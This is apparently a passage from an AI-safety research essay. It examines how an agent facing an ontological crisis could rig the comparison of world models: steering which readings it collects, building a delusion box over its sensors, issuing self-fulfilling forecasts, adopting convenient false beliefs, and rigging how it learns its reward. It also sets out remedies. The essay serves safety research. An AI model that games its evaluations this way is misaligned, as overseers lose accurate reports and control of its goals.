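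With a third sensor, the agent also can't gradually shift the meaning of the hidden fact from the state of the door towards one of the readings. The data from two sensors determined only the product of (1 − 2a) and (1 − 2b), where a and b are the sensors' error rates, but three sensors give one such product for each pair. All three products are 0.64, so 1 minus twice the error rate must be 0.8 or −0.8 for every sensor, and each error rate must be either 10% or 90%.

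The 90% solution is the honest model with "locked" and "unlocked" swapped. An agent that adopts it without rewording its goal will try to keep the door unlocked. The swapped model gives every record the same probability as the honest model does, so adding sensors will never rule it out. Recording when someone turns the key would not rule it out either, because the swapped model can include a rule that turning the key to "locked" makes the door "unlocked". The designers can avoid this particular problem by describing the goal by its role, as the state that turning the key to "locked" brings about.

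Even then, turning the key moves the bolt and usually changes all three readings. The honest model includes all these variables, so an agent that has adopted it can still take "sensor 1 shows locked" as its goal, or "most sensors show locked", which agrees with the state of the door on 97.2% of days. More observables can determine which model is right without determining which of its variables the goal refers to.

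Model B's supporters can respond by adding a direct link between sensors 2 and 3, so that sensor 3 differs from sensor 1 about 11% of the time when sensor 2 matches sensor 1 and 50% of the time when it doesn't. This restores the exact tie, but the model now needs three adjustable rates where the honest model needs one. At a rule of thumb of about 5 bits per parameter for a thousand observations, the two extra rates add about 10 bits to the model's description. Extra sensors therefore help partly by making evasions longer to describe.

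### Learning from changed conditions

Interventions provide another kind of observation. For example, forcing sensor 1 to show "locked" distinguished the honest model from the original model B. Some theorems also show that an agent that copes well with enough changes must already have an accurate model.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that sees part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility. Someone may first change the environment, for instance by fixing a variable's value or adding noise to it, and the agent knows what the change was. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret under every such change and every random mixture of them, its choices determine the full causal model of everything that influences its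 utility. This holds except in environments whose probabilities balance in a very particular way. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret.

The proof works by finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must bet on whether the door is locked, seeing only that sensor 1 shows "unlocked". It knows that, before the sensor took its reading, someone locked the door with probability m and otherwise left it alone. The probability that the door is locked and the sensor shows "unlocked" is 0.1m + 0.05(1 − m). The probability that it is unlocked and the sensor shows "unlocked" is 0.45(1 − m). The two are equal when m is 0.8, so a good agent bets on "unlocked" below that value and on "locked" above it. If the sensor misreported 5% of the time instead of 10%, the agent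 would switch at 0.9. An agent that treated the sensor reading as the state of the door would never switch. Anyone who watches where an agent switches can therefore work out the error rate it relies on.

This seems to support premise 3, since performance under changed conditions reveals a latent variable. But the theorem assumes the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable, including the latent ones. To confirm that it does, somebody has to know the state of the door. The theorem also applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it doesn't cover walking down a corridor, though Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this condition.

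A more basic limitation is that the theorem takes the utility function as given. As Friedl and colleagues note, it therefore doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an agent sees only sensor 2 and has to bet on what sensor 1 shows. To bet well, it needs to know about the door, which influences both sensors. Good performance would show that the agent's model includes the door, but not that the agent cares about it.

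Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the idea to agents that act over many steps. They give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, it can commit to an action leading to a particular state at most k times in n attempts, or to its doing so more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches gives an estimate P̂ of the probability P that the action leads to that state. If the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, then

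|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.045 of the true value. The bound tightens as the agent handles longer goals. An agent that is good only at choosing the next step may not have learned any of these probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. However, the theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables to be equally flexible. Even the corridor is not fully observable, because its three middle cells produce the same reading.

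*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses partly observed environments by replacing hidden states with *tests*. A test pairs a series of actions with a possible sensor reading, such as "press right twice, then read 'right end'". Nayebi proves that an agent that bets well on average on a set of tests must remember any difference in its history that changes which bets are clearly best. Bets at even odds reveal only whether the agent treats each result as more or less likely than not. Offering the agent choices between a bet on the test and lotteries with different chances of winning reveals the probability it assigns to the result.

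These results apply only to the tests used to evaluate the agent. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test. For premise 3, this means designers have to include tests that bear on the goal, but some goals may have no such test.

### Giving relevant readings more weight

Most readings have little to do with any particular goal. Suppose a camera beside the door also films the street, and a new model predicts the traffic 5 bits per day better but treats the door as always locked. It does 0.32 bits per day worse on the two sensors, so its total score still improves by 4.68 bits per day. With an unweighted score, better predictions about the street can outweigh errors about the door.

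A related problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model and then plans with it, is called *objective mismatch*. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 models of a simulated cart that balances a pole. Models that predicted an expert's movements well tended to earn more reward, but this relationship did not hold on data that covered more of the possible situations.

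The researchers then took one model and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the controller's reward, with a penalty for losing predictive accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's likelihood on its test data improved slightly. The same method could search for models that predict a high reward, which is how an agent might find a convenient model.

A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of actions. Newer models show the same pattern. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, compared successful and failed plans in a simulated task of pushing a block into place. Their prediction errors largely overlapped, even in unfamiliar conditions. Changing the colour of the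 agent's marker cut one model's success rate from 50.8% to 12%.

One response is to require accuracy only where it matters for decisions. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that we should distinguish models only by the policies and functions to which we will apply them. Let v be a function that gives each state a number, and let γ discount the future. For a given policy, the *Bellman update* of v at state s is

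r(s) + γE[v(s′)],

the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average of v over the next state s′. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every combination of the two. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can disregard whatever is unrelated to the task, and can outperform ordinary ones of the same capacity.

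This is a sensible way to build a model for a fixed goal, but it would defeat the purpose of the improvement requirement. Suppose the corridor agent decides that all five cells count as the goal. The reward is then 1 everywhere and every state has the same value, so any model of the agent's movements gives the correct update, even one in which the buttons do nothing. Because the convenient goal makes this false model as good as the true one, what the agent would gain by restating its goal again affects which model passes.

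Designers can avoid this by fixing the weights before the agent proposes anything. Lambert and colleagues tried a version of this, giving more weight to situations close to an expert's path. Their method learned the balancing task from less data, but it needs the expert's path in advance. An agent in an ontological crisis is likely to face situations for which there is no expert to copy.

Even fixed weights need some care, for two reasons. They should depend on the situation and not on the result. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% and designers count errors on wet days three times. A forecaster then minimises

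−3 × 0.7 × log₂ p − 0.3 × log₂(1 − p),

and does best by reporting p = 2.1/2.4 = 87.5%. The weighted score is no longer proper.

Large weights also break the guarantee against luck. That guarantee requires the probability ratio R to average at most 1 when the incumbent is true. Multiplying log loss by a weight w replaces R with Rʷ. With a weight of 2, the average at the deciding press in a four-cell corridor is about 16.3, almost entirely because of the 5% chance that R is 18. With any weight between 0 and 1, the average stays at or below 1, so the bound of 2⁻ᵏ still holds. Designers should therefore reduce the weight on observations of the street and leave the weight on the door sensors at 1.

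### Which proper score to use

After choosing the observations, designers must choose a score. Log loss and the Brier score can rank imperfect forecasts differently, as the rain example showed, and this matters when one of the models is convenient. Suppose the agent's honest candidate includes the door but is overconfident, assuming an error rate of 1% per sensor instead of 10%. The rival model again has the door always locked and the sensors showing noise. The table gives expected scores for the two original sensors, with the Brier score summed over the four possible outcomes.

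| Model | Log loss (bits per day) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Door matters, 10% error rate (true) | 1.68 | 0.65 |
| Door matters, 1% error rate | 2.04 | 0.67 |
| Door always locked, sensors show noise | 2.00 | 0.75 |

The convenient model scores slightly better on log loss, because the sensors disagree on 18% of days and the model with the door is overconfident, predicting disagreement on only 2%. The model with the door does clearly better on the Brier score, which penalizes confident errors less heavily. An agent that could pick the score after seeing the data would pick log loss here.

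This doesn't make the Brier score safer in general. In the five-cell corridor, both it and log loss rank the lazy one-cell model above the four-cell incumbent. Log loss also has another advantage besides its links to description length and the guarantee against luck. Its total is the same whether designers score a day's readings together or one at a time.

A better remedy is to make the honest candidate more accurate by estimating the error rate from the data. This would bring the overconfident model close to the true one, and it would then beat the convenient model on both scores. The near-best rule also helps, because once someone has proposed the model with the 10% error rate, the convenient model falls about 32 bits behind it in 100 days.

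### When the new model redescribes the observations

So far, both models have predicted the same readings, but a new ontology may also change what counts as a reading. The philosopher N. R. Hanson argued in 1958 that observation is "theory-laden". He imagined Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Brahe believed that the sun goes round the earth, and Kepler believed the opposite. In one sense they see the same thing, but Brahe sees the sun rise and Kepler sees the earth turn towards it.

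If each model describes the observations in its own terms, their scores are not comparable. Suppose the incumbent predicts the temperature to the nearest degree and the candidate to the nearest tenth of a degree. If all ten tenths within a degree are equally likely, the candidate's score is worse by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per reading, even though it predicts the degree equally well. An agent could exploit this by proposing a model that describes the weather more coarsely and so appears to predict it better.

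The simplest solution is to require each model to predict the raw signals, such as the digits that reach the agent from its thermometer, and to score those predictions. Tycho's and Kepler's theories, for example, could both predict the brightness recorded by a light meter. De Blanc assumes that models share the same signals, since he treats the sets of possible sensor signals and actions as fixed features of the agent's body. He leaves open what to do when someone replaces the sensors or motors, or when two models divide time into steps of different lengths.

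A real ontological crisis will probably involve new sensors, because new instruments often reveal what the old model lacks. The incumbent model may assign no probabilities to the new signals, so someone has to extend it. An agent that wants to discard the incumbent could extend it badly. If a new instrument produces one of 256 signals and the extended incumbent treats them all as equally likely, its log loss is 8 bits per reading, and almost any candidate can beat it. Designers could score only the old sensors until someone with no stake in the result has extended the incumbent, but this would delay their use of the most informative evidence.

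Raw signals let the designers compare two models but don't provide a common way to express the goal in both. A *predictive state representation* provides one by listing the probability of success for each of a set of tests, given the agent's history so far, rather than describing a hidden state. Nayebi calls this list the *predictive state*. Any two models that predict the same signals and allow the same actions can be written in this form, whatever hidden variables they use.

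In the corridor with a perfect sensor, the old goal cell passes both tests below, but each of the two candidates for the new goal cell passes only one.

| Test | Old cell 4 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press left, then right, and read "right end" | passes | fails | passes |
| Press left three times and read "left end" | passes | passes | fails |

The two tests express the original ambiguity without mentioning cells. If the designers had written the goal as the first test, the agent would have known to go to the right end. It would not have had to translate the goal, because the test means the same under both models. This is an advantage over a goal defined as a number attached to a cell. But the designers must choose the right test before anyone knows that the two tests will give different results. The predictive state contains both tests and gives no basis for choosing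 between them.

A goal defined by what the sensors would show under various actions is still a goal about sensor readings. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a line of work on reinforcement learning in which an agent receives only a stream of observations, so its goals must be about steering what it observes. Adding tests makes deception harder, since a picture taped over a camera stops working as soon as the agent moves the camera. But an agent that controls everything its sensors receive can make every test succeed. A stranger's happiness, meanwhile, may not affect the result of any test the agent could run.

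## Agents that act to improve their own score

According to premise 4, the agent can raise the score only by predicting better. This is nearly true of a forecaster that only watches, but the agent in an ontological crisis also acts, and its actions partly determine which readings it gets. The theory of proper scores usually assumes that the forecaster can't influence the predicted event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote a 1956 paper that makes this assumption explicitly.

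An agent rewarded for a low loss will look for readings that are easy to predict, while one that wants a convenient candidate to replace the incumbent will look for readings, possibly quite different ones, that the candidate predicts better than the incumbent.

### Making the world easy to predict

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* is roughly that living things perceive and act to keep their surprise low. The surprise of an observation is its log loss under the organism's model. One objection, the *dark-room problem*, is that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, argues that such a life has limited appeal, so perception and action must do more than reduce surprise.

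Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that animals have expectations, some inherited, such as not being dehydrated. Most animals would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising, although *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* allows that a bat might not.

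The reply depends on expectations that don't change with experience. If a creature permanently expects light 90% of the time, each dark reading carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of surprise and each light one carries 0.15. But a creature that starts with no opinion and learns might give darkness a probability of 101/102 after a hundred dark readings, so the next one would carry only 0.014 bits. Under the reply, some of the creature's preferences are therefore fixed predictions. That may be a good account of animals, but it would defeat the purpose of the improvement requirement, because what the agent wants would affect how well its model scores.

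A simpler way to protect the improvement requirement is to score both models on the same data. In a dark room, both models soon predict darkness, so neither gains. The left end of a five-cell corridor is similar. If the agent keeps pressing left there instead of crossing the corridor, the four-cell model's average loss falls from 1.46 bits per press to 0.57. The five-cell model's average loss there is also 0.57 bits, so the difference between them is zero.

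This stops the agent from using a dark room to get a new model approved, but the agent can still use one to protect an old model. If the agent finds the old model convenient, it can stay where every rival makes the same predictions as the old model, so no rival will ever beat it by the required margin.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau analysed a more powerful way to make the world predictable. Their *delusion box* is a program, written by the agent, that sits between the world and the agent's sensors and can change any reading. They argue that a prediction-seeking agent, which receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input and 0 otherwise, will use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence.

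The argument depends on how quickly the agent learns. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the worlds the agent still considers possible, weighted by probability, so a world with initial probability ρ takes about −log₂ ρ mistakes to learn. If the agent initially assigns probability 2⁻¹⁰ to a box existing and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to its actual world, box included, it needs about ten mistakes to learn that there is a box and about a thousand to learn everything else. It can avoid most of those thousand mistakes by blocking out the world as soon as it finds the box. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that such arguments are not complete proofs but also apply to an agent that uses only its most probable model.

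Ring and Orseau also describe a knowledge-seeking agent, which prefers inputs that it considered improbable. They argue that an ideal version of this agent would not consistently use the box, because it can learn nothing about the outside world from its own program.

Scoring both models on the same data doesn't solve the problem of the delusion box. The agent whose goal is for a door to be locked can program the box to show "locked" on both sensors every day, then propose a model in which the door is now permanently locked and the sensors have become perfect. The incumbent model doesn't include the box and still gives this pair of readings a probability of 0.41, so the candidate gains 1.29 bits per day and passes a 26.6-bit margin in 21 days. An accurate candidate that includes the box would predict the readings equally well, so it can't beat the convenient one without the evidence that untouched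 sensors would have provided.

### Choosing where to look

An agent can also influence the comparison without changing any readings, by choosing where to collect them. Suppose a convenient candidate gains 0.2 bits per observation over the incumbent in room A and loses 0.3 in room B. If the agent spends a share s of its time in room A, the average gain is

0.2s − 0.3(1 − s) = 0.5s − 0.3,

which is positive when s is more than 60%. An agent that divides its time equally loses 0.05 bits per observation, so the candidate should fail. If it spends 80% of its time in room A, it gains 0.1 bits per observation and reaches the 26.6-bit margin after about 266 observations. Every reading is genuine and both models are scored on all of them.

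This trick works only against a false incumbent. If the incumbent is true, no candidate has a positive expected gain in any room. The guarantee against luck also holds when the agent uses past readings to choose where to go next, because the probability ratio R still averages at most 1 at each step. But in an ontological crisis the incumbent is false, so the agent can look for the places where the incumbent predicts worst.

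In the five-cell corridor, the one-cell model beats the four-cell incumbent mainly at cell 4, where the incumbent assigns a high probability to the right end. An agent that wants the one-cell model can therefore raise that model's score by pacing between cells 3 and 4. The table compares the average savings from this and from walking end to end, excluding description lengths.

| Agent's behaviour | Presses until the one-cell model passes a 26.6-bit margin | How far it is then behind the five-cell model |
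|---|---|---|
| Walks from end to end | 108 | 69 bits |
| Paces between cells 3 and 4 | 19 | 3 bits |

Pacing gets the model approved much sooner. More worryingly, as the last column shows, it also lets the one-cell model satisfy a near-best rule with a tolerance of 26.6 bits. Almost every reading in the middle of the corridor is "neither", which the one-cell model predicts fairly well, so it falls only 0.17 bits per press behind the true model.

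One remedy is to weight each observation by the inverse of the probability that the agent would make it, a method that Boeken and colleagues attribute to Chen and colleagues (2011). In the two-room example, an agent that visits room A with probability 0.8 has an expected weighted gain of

0.8 × (0.2/0.8) + 0.2 × (−0.3/0.2) = −0.1.

The probabilities cancel, so the result is −0.1 however the agent divides its time. The designers have to know the probabilities, and every room must have some chance of being visited. Weights above 1 would also break the guarantee against luck. If each room has at least a 10% chance, the designers can avoid weights above 1 by multiplying all the weights by 0.1, but evidence then accumulates ten times more slowly.

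They should also define the rooms themselves. An agent that divided room A into ten rooms, each with the same gain of 0.2 bits, would raise the total from 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 to 10 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.7.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Sometimes a prediction affects what happens. If a newspaper forecasts that a bank will fail, its readers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Researchers call such predictions *performative*. Let p be the published probability of a bank run, and f(p) the probability of a run once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if p = f(p), that is, if p is a *fixed point* of f.

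Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecaster could publish any of them and be right. The next table adds a fourth possible forecast and the expected Brier score, where lower is better.

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
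|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting that a run is certain. This report is inaccurate, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the forecaster still gains. A proper score rewards accuracy when the probabilities are fixed, but here the forecaster can change them. Even a forecaster restricted to accurate reports would have no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance, since the two score equally well.

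Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this weakness in some situations, including ones with only one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about f, the best report is almost never a fixed point. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, designers can choose a score that makes the best report as close to accurate as they like. But such scores penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than equal errors at others, so a system trained on them might predict badly where the penalties are small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation in a two-outcome model, and constructs a simple class of scores that discourages it.

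With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every way a forecast could influence the outcome probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters with five possible outcomes, where the forecast had a randomly chosen linear influence on the probabilities, using a score equivalent to the Brier score. In 948 completed runs, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, which is about the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. These are toy models, so we can't infer from them how large a real forecaster's errors would be.

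A better approach is to change what the forecaster optimises. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that it choose a forecast while holding fixed the probabilities that result from its current one, then repeat the process with the new probabilities. With a strictly proper score, this process can only settle at a fixed point, where the forecast matches the probability it produces. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% next reports f(0.5) = 47.6% and continues down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, and the forecaster never tries to influence the bank, though what happens to the bank still depends on the starting forecast.

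Scoring two models on the same data doesn't remove the effect of a performative prediction. Suppose the incumbent predicts a run with probability 10% and the candidate with probability 90%. If the agent publishes the candidate's forecast, the chance of a run becomes 90%, and the candidate gains an average of 2.54 bits per occasion. At that rate, eleven occasions are enough to pass a 26.6-bit margin. If the agent had published the incumbent's forecast instead, the incumbent would have gained the same average amount, so the comparison favors whichever model the agent acts on.

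The improvement requirement contains part of a solution, because its models predict readings given the agent's actions. If publishing a forecast counts as an action, a good model can predict what happens after a forecast of 10% and after one of 90%. Boeken and colleagues develop this idea for forecasts in general. In their example, a forecaster predicts many Covid-19 cases, so the government imposes social distancing, which prevents the cases. If the government always reacts this way, and does nothing when the forecast is low, neither forecast can be right. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be few cases with distancing and many without it. Boeken and colleagues show that if we know only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if its conditions cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome.

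A forecaster who makes conditional forecasts can still lie about conditions that never occur. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on route A hard to predict. The forecaster falsely announces a terrible jam there, so every driver takes route B, where traffic is easier to predict. The forecast for route B is accurate, and nobody discovers that the one for route A was false.

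In an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports honestly, the decision-maker picks the first option, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, and the forecaster gets a better expected score of 0.19. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores cannot, in general, prevent this kind of manipulation, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice.

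They propose subtracting the part of the score that comes from the question's difficulty. A perfectly accurate forecaster would score 0.25 on the first option and 0.19 on the second, so after subtraction both forecasters above score zero. The designers can estimate how much to subtract from repeated outcomes, if they have at least two for each option that people choose. The improvement requirement does something similar by comparing two models, since unpredictability in the readings worsens both scores equally. Steering towards easy questions therefore gains nothing in itself. But after subtraction the dishonest forecaster still does no worse than the honest one, because there is no evidence about the option that nobody chose. Similarly, a convenient model could be wrong about exactly the places it gives the agent a reason to avoid.

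### One false belief for ten accurate ones

In the examples so far, the agent gains by choosing or changing what it observes. In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case in which holding a false belief improves the score. Joyce and Weatherson (2019) examine it in detail in *Accuracy and the Imps*. In Greaves's case, Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If q is her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will independently come out to play with probability 1 − q/2.

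If Emily believes her eyes, q is 1 and each of the ten children comes out with probability one half. The best she can do is assign each a probability of one half, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, q is 0 and all ten are certain to come out. Her false belief then adds a penalty of 1, but she predicts the ten children perfectly, so her total penalty falls from 2.5 to 1.

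For any q, and with accurate beliefs about the ten children, the expected total is

(1 − q)² + 10(q/2)(1 − q/2).

This total falls steadily as q falls from 1 to 0, so moving towards the false belief always improves the score. With four children in the summerhouse, the total would be 1 whatever Emily believed, and with fewer than four she would score best by believing what she saw.

Joyce and Weatherson object that this calculation scores only eleven beliefs, although Emily's probabilities also commit her to beliefs about combinations of the eleven claims. One such belief concerns the claim that the child in front of her is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. After the bribe this claim is true, but Emily is certain that it is false. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are present. If the Brier score is applied to all of them, the honest beliefs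 receive a penalty of 0.999 and the bribed ones a penalty of 2. Joyce and Weatherson prove that, under a wide range of proper scores, the same reversal happens whenever a bribe makes someone certain of a complete description that is false.

They have a more ordinary reason for scoring complete descriptions. Suppose one forecaster predicts a single storm this week, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Another gives no chance of a storm on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. Scoring each day separately gives the first forecaster a total Brier penalty of 1.125 and the second a penalty of 1, even though only the first predicted a storm. Scoring the whole week as one outcome gives penalties of 1.125 and 2.

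Log loss already handles complete descriptions, since its total is the same whether we score their parts together or one after another. Emily's loss would also be infinite if she took the full bribe, because she would give probability 0 to something true. But a partial bribe still lowers her expected loss. If she lowers her belief in the visible child to 6%, each of the others comes out with probability 97%, and her expected loss is 4.06 + 1.94 = 6.0 bits, compared with 10 bits if she believes her eyes. Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out bribes that stop short of certainty.

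Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, respond by distinguishing a belief from the act of adopting it. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on the list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. We should judge beliefs like the detective's record, by how well they fit the world and not by what they cause. By that standard the bribed Emily is irrational, because she can see that a different set of beliefs, one that includes the visible child, would be more accurate than hers.

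This explains well what is wrong with taking the bribe, but an agent built to maximise its score will take it anyway. Designers would have to build the distinction into the agent's training. The procedure of Oesterheld and colleagues does roughly this, because it holds the world fixed while the forecaster improves its report. Suppose the bribed Emily starts with the ten children held fixed. She improves her score by admitting that the eleventh is there. Once she does, the ten become unpredictable, and she adjusts her beliefs about them too. She ends with the honest beliefs but a worse total score than she started with.

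The improvement requirement also gives some protection if the test takes place before the agent adopts the candidate. While Emily still believes her eyes, the ten other children each come out half the time. A candidate that gives the visible child 6% and each of the ten 97% then loses 29.6 bits per walk, while her incumbent beliefs lose 10. But if she may adopt the candidate on trial, the children respond to her new belief and the candidate gains 4 bits per walk over her incumbent beliefs, so it passes a 26.6-bit margin after seven walks.

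### Taking the test out of the agent's control

These cases suggest that the designers should compare the models before the agent acts on the candidate, because acting on a self-fulfilling model during a trial period can make its predictions true. But testing only while the agent acts on the incumbent favors the incumbent. In the bank example, a run has a 10% chance while the agent publishes a forecast of 10%, so a rival forecast of 90% looks wrong even though it would be just as accurate if published.

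Publishing neither forecast during the test would be fairer. Each model could record its predictions where neither people nor the part of the agent that plans can read them. Oesterheld and colleagues mention similar earlier proposals, in which an AI system predicts a world that its prediction cannot influence. Designers could also use readings they collected and stored before the agent existed, since the agent can't change them. They must keep those readings hidden, however, or the agent could choose a candidate to fit them.

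Someone other than the agent should also choose the observations used for scoring. The designers might reserve a random 10% of the agent's time for experiments from a fixed list and score models only on those readings. If the experiments in the corridor are complete crossings, the agent can't raise the one-cell model's score by pacing between cells 3 and 4. The drawback is that the agent collects usable evidence a tenth as fast.

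A good chooser would look for places where the models disagree, much as Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent looks for inputs it doesn't expect. To compare the one-cell and five-cell models, it would send the agent to one end of the corridor and have it press towards the wall. The five-cell model gains about 2.06 bits per press there, so 13 presses separate the models by more than 26.6 bits. The same experiment would never distinguish the four-cell model from the five-cell model. The chooser therefore needs to know which models are under consideration, and the agent must not be able to conceal a rival model that would do better.

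Even if a party with no stake in the result chooses the experiments, it still relies on the sensors. If the agent has programmed a delusion box between tests, every experiment on the list will produce the readings the agent chose. The designers need at least one instrument that the agent can't reach and that measures something relevant to the goal. For the locked door, a person could try the handle.

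A model that passes a sealed test can still become inaccurate once the agent uses it. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 50% when nobody publishes a forecast, and the model predicts this correctly. Publishing the prediction lowers the chance to 47.6%. The error here is small, but it grows with the agent's influence. A sealed test can't measure this error because it excludes that influence.

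## Conditions that could be added

The improvement requirement doesn't stop the agent from collecting a record that suits it, or from translating its goal conveniently once a new model has passed. Designers could address these problems with further conditions, though each has a drawback.

### Learning the model before applying the goal

A goal can't bias the choice of a model if the agent chooses the model first. Hibbard built an agent design on this idea in 2012. The agent first infers a model from its history of actions and readings, and then calculates utility from the states of that model. For a history h, it selects the program

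λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|),

where |q| is the length of the program q in bits, P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the readings in h, and argmax means the program for which the product is largest. Taking minus the logarithm shows that this program minimises |q| − log₂ P(h | q), which is the two-part description length. Utility appears nowhere in the formula. There is also no incumbent, so a convenient model gets no help from a bad one.

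In the second step, the agent works out which histories z of hidden states could lie behind its readings and averages their utilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

If the goal is a locked door, for instance, the utility is the probability that the door is locked according to the selected model.

Until some step M, the agent follows a training goal that rewards only learning. This period can be too short. Suppose the one-cell model of a five-cell corridor takes 15 bits to state and the five-cell model takes 60. After ten crossings, the average description length is 63 bits with the one-cell model and 83 bits with the five-cell model. The five-cell model gives the shorter description only from the eighteenth crossing. If the designers switch on the real goal after ten crossings, the agent will start work believing that it has already finished. Hibbard suggests setting M according to how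 accurately the model predicts, and alternating between learning and working afterwards. The learning periods give the agent a reason to keep crossing the corridor.

The design also gives the agent a reason to leave its sensors alone. In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch takes a random position every four steps, and the agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. The agent sees the switch through a sensor it can override. If it watches, it predicts three of every four steps correctly and guesses the fourth, averaging 0.875, whereas if it permanently overrides the sensor, it can only guess and averages 0.5. Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof. He notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to watch.

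The weak point of Hibbard's design is the goal. The designers have to write it before the model exists, so they can only give specifications, such as descriptions, pictures or measurements, which the agent then matches to something in the model it learns. Hibbard admits that the specifications may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this, but an ontological crisis happens because they didn't know enough. "Type-6 token" matches nothing in a nuclear model, and "the cell at the right end, three steps from the left end" partly matches two cells of the longer corridor. Hibbard's design therefore prevents the goal from influencing which model the agent chooses, but doesn't settle how the agent translates the goal into that model.

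### Putting the restatement outside the agent's influence

An agent could settle on a translation by gathering evidence about what its designers meant, but it might then choose evidence that favours an easy goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for agents that learn their reward function while they act. In the paper, a learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after each complete history h.

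The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment μ determine the probability of each reward function, and the history only provides evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

It is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn,

Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

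Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Choosing the right career gives a reward of 10 if that career is banking, which is easy, and 1 if it is medicine, which is harder.

| What the child expects | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either answer | even odds | even odds | uninfluenceable |
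| Each parent independently gives either answer with even odds | even odds | even odds | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |

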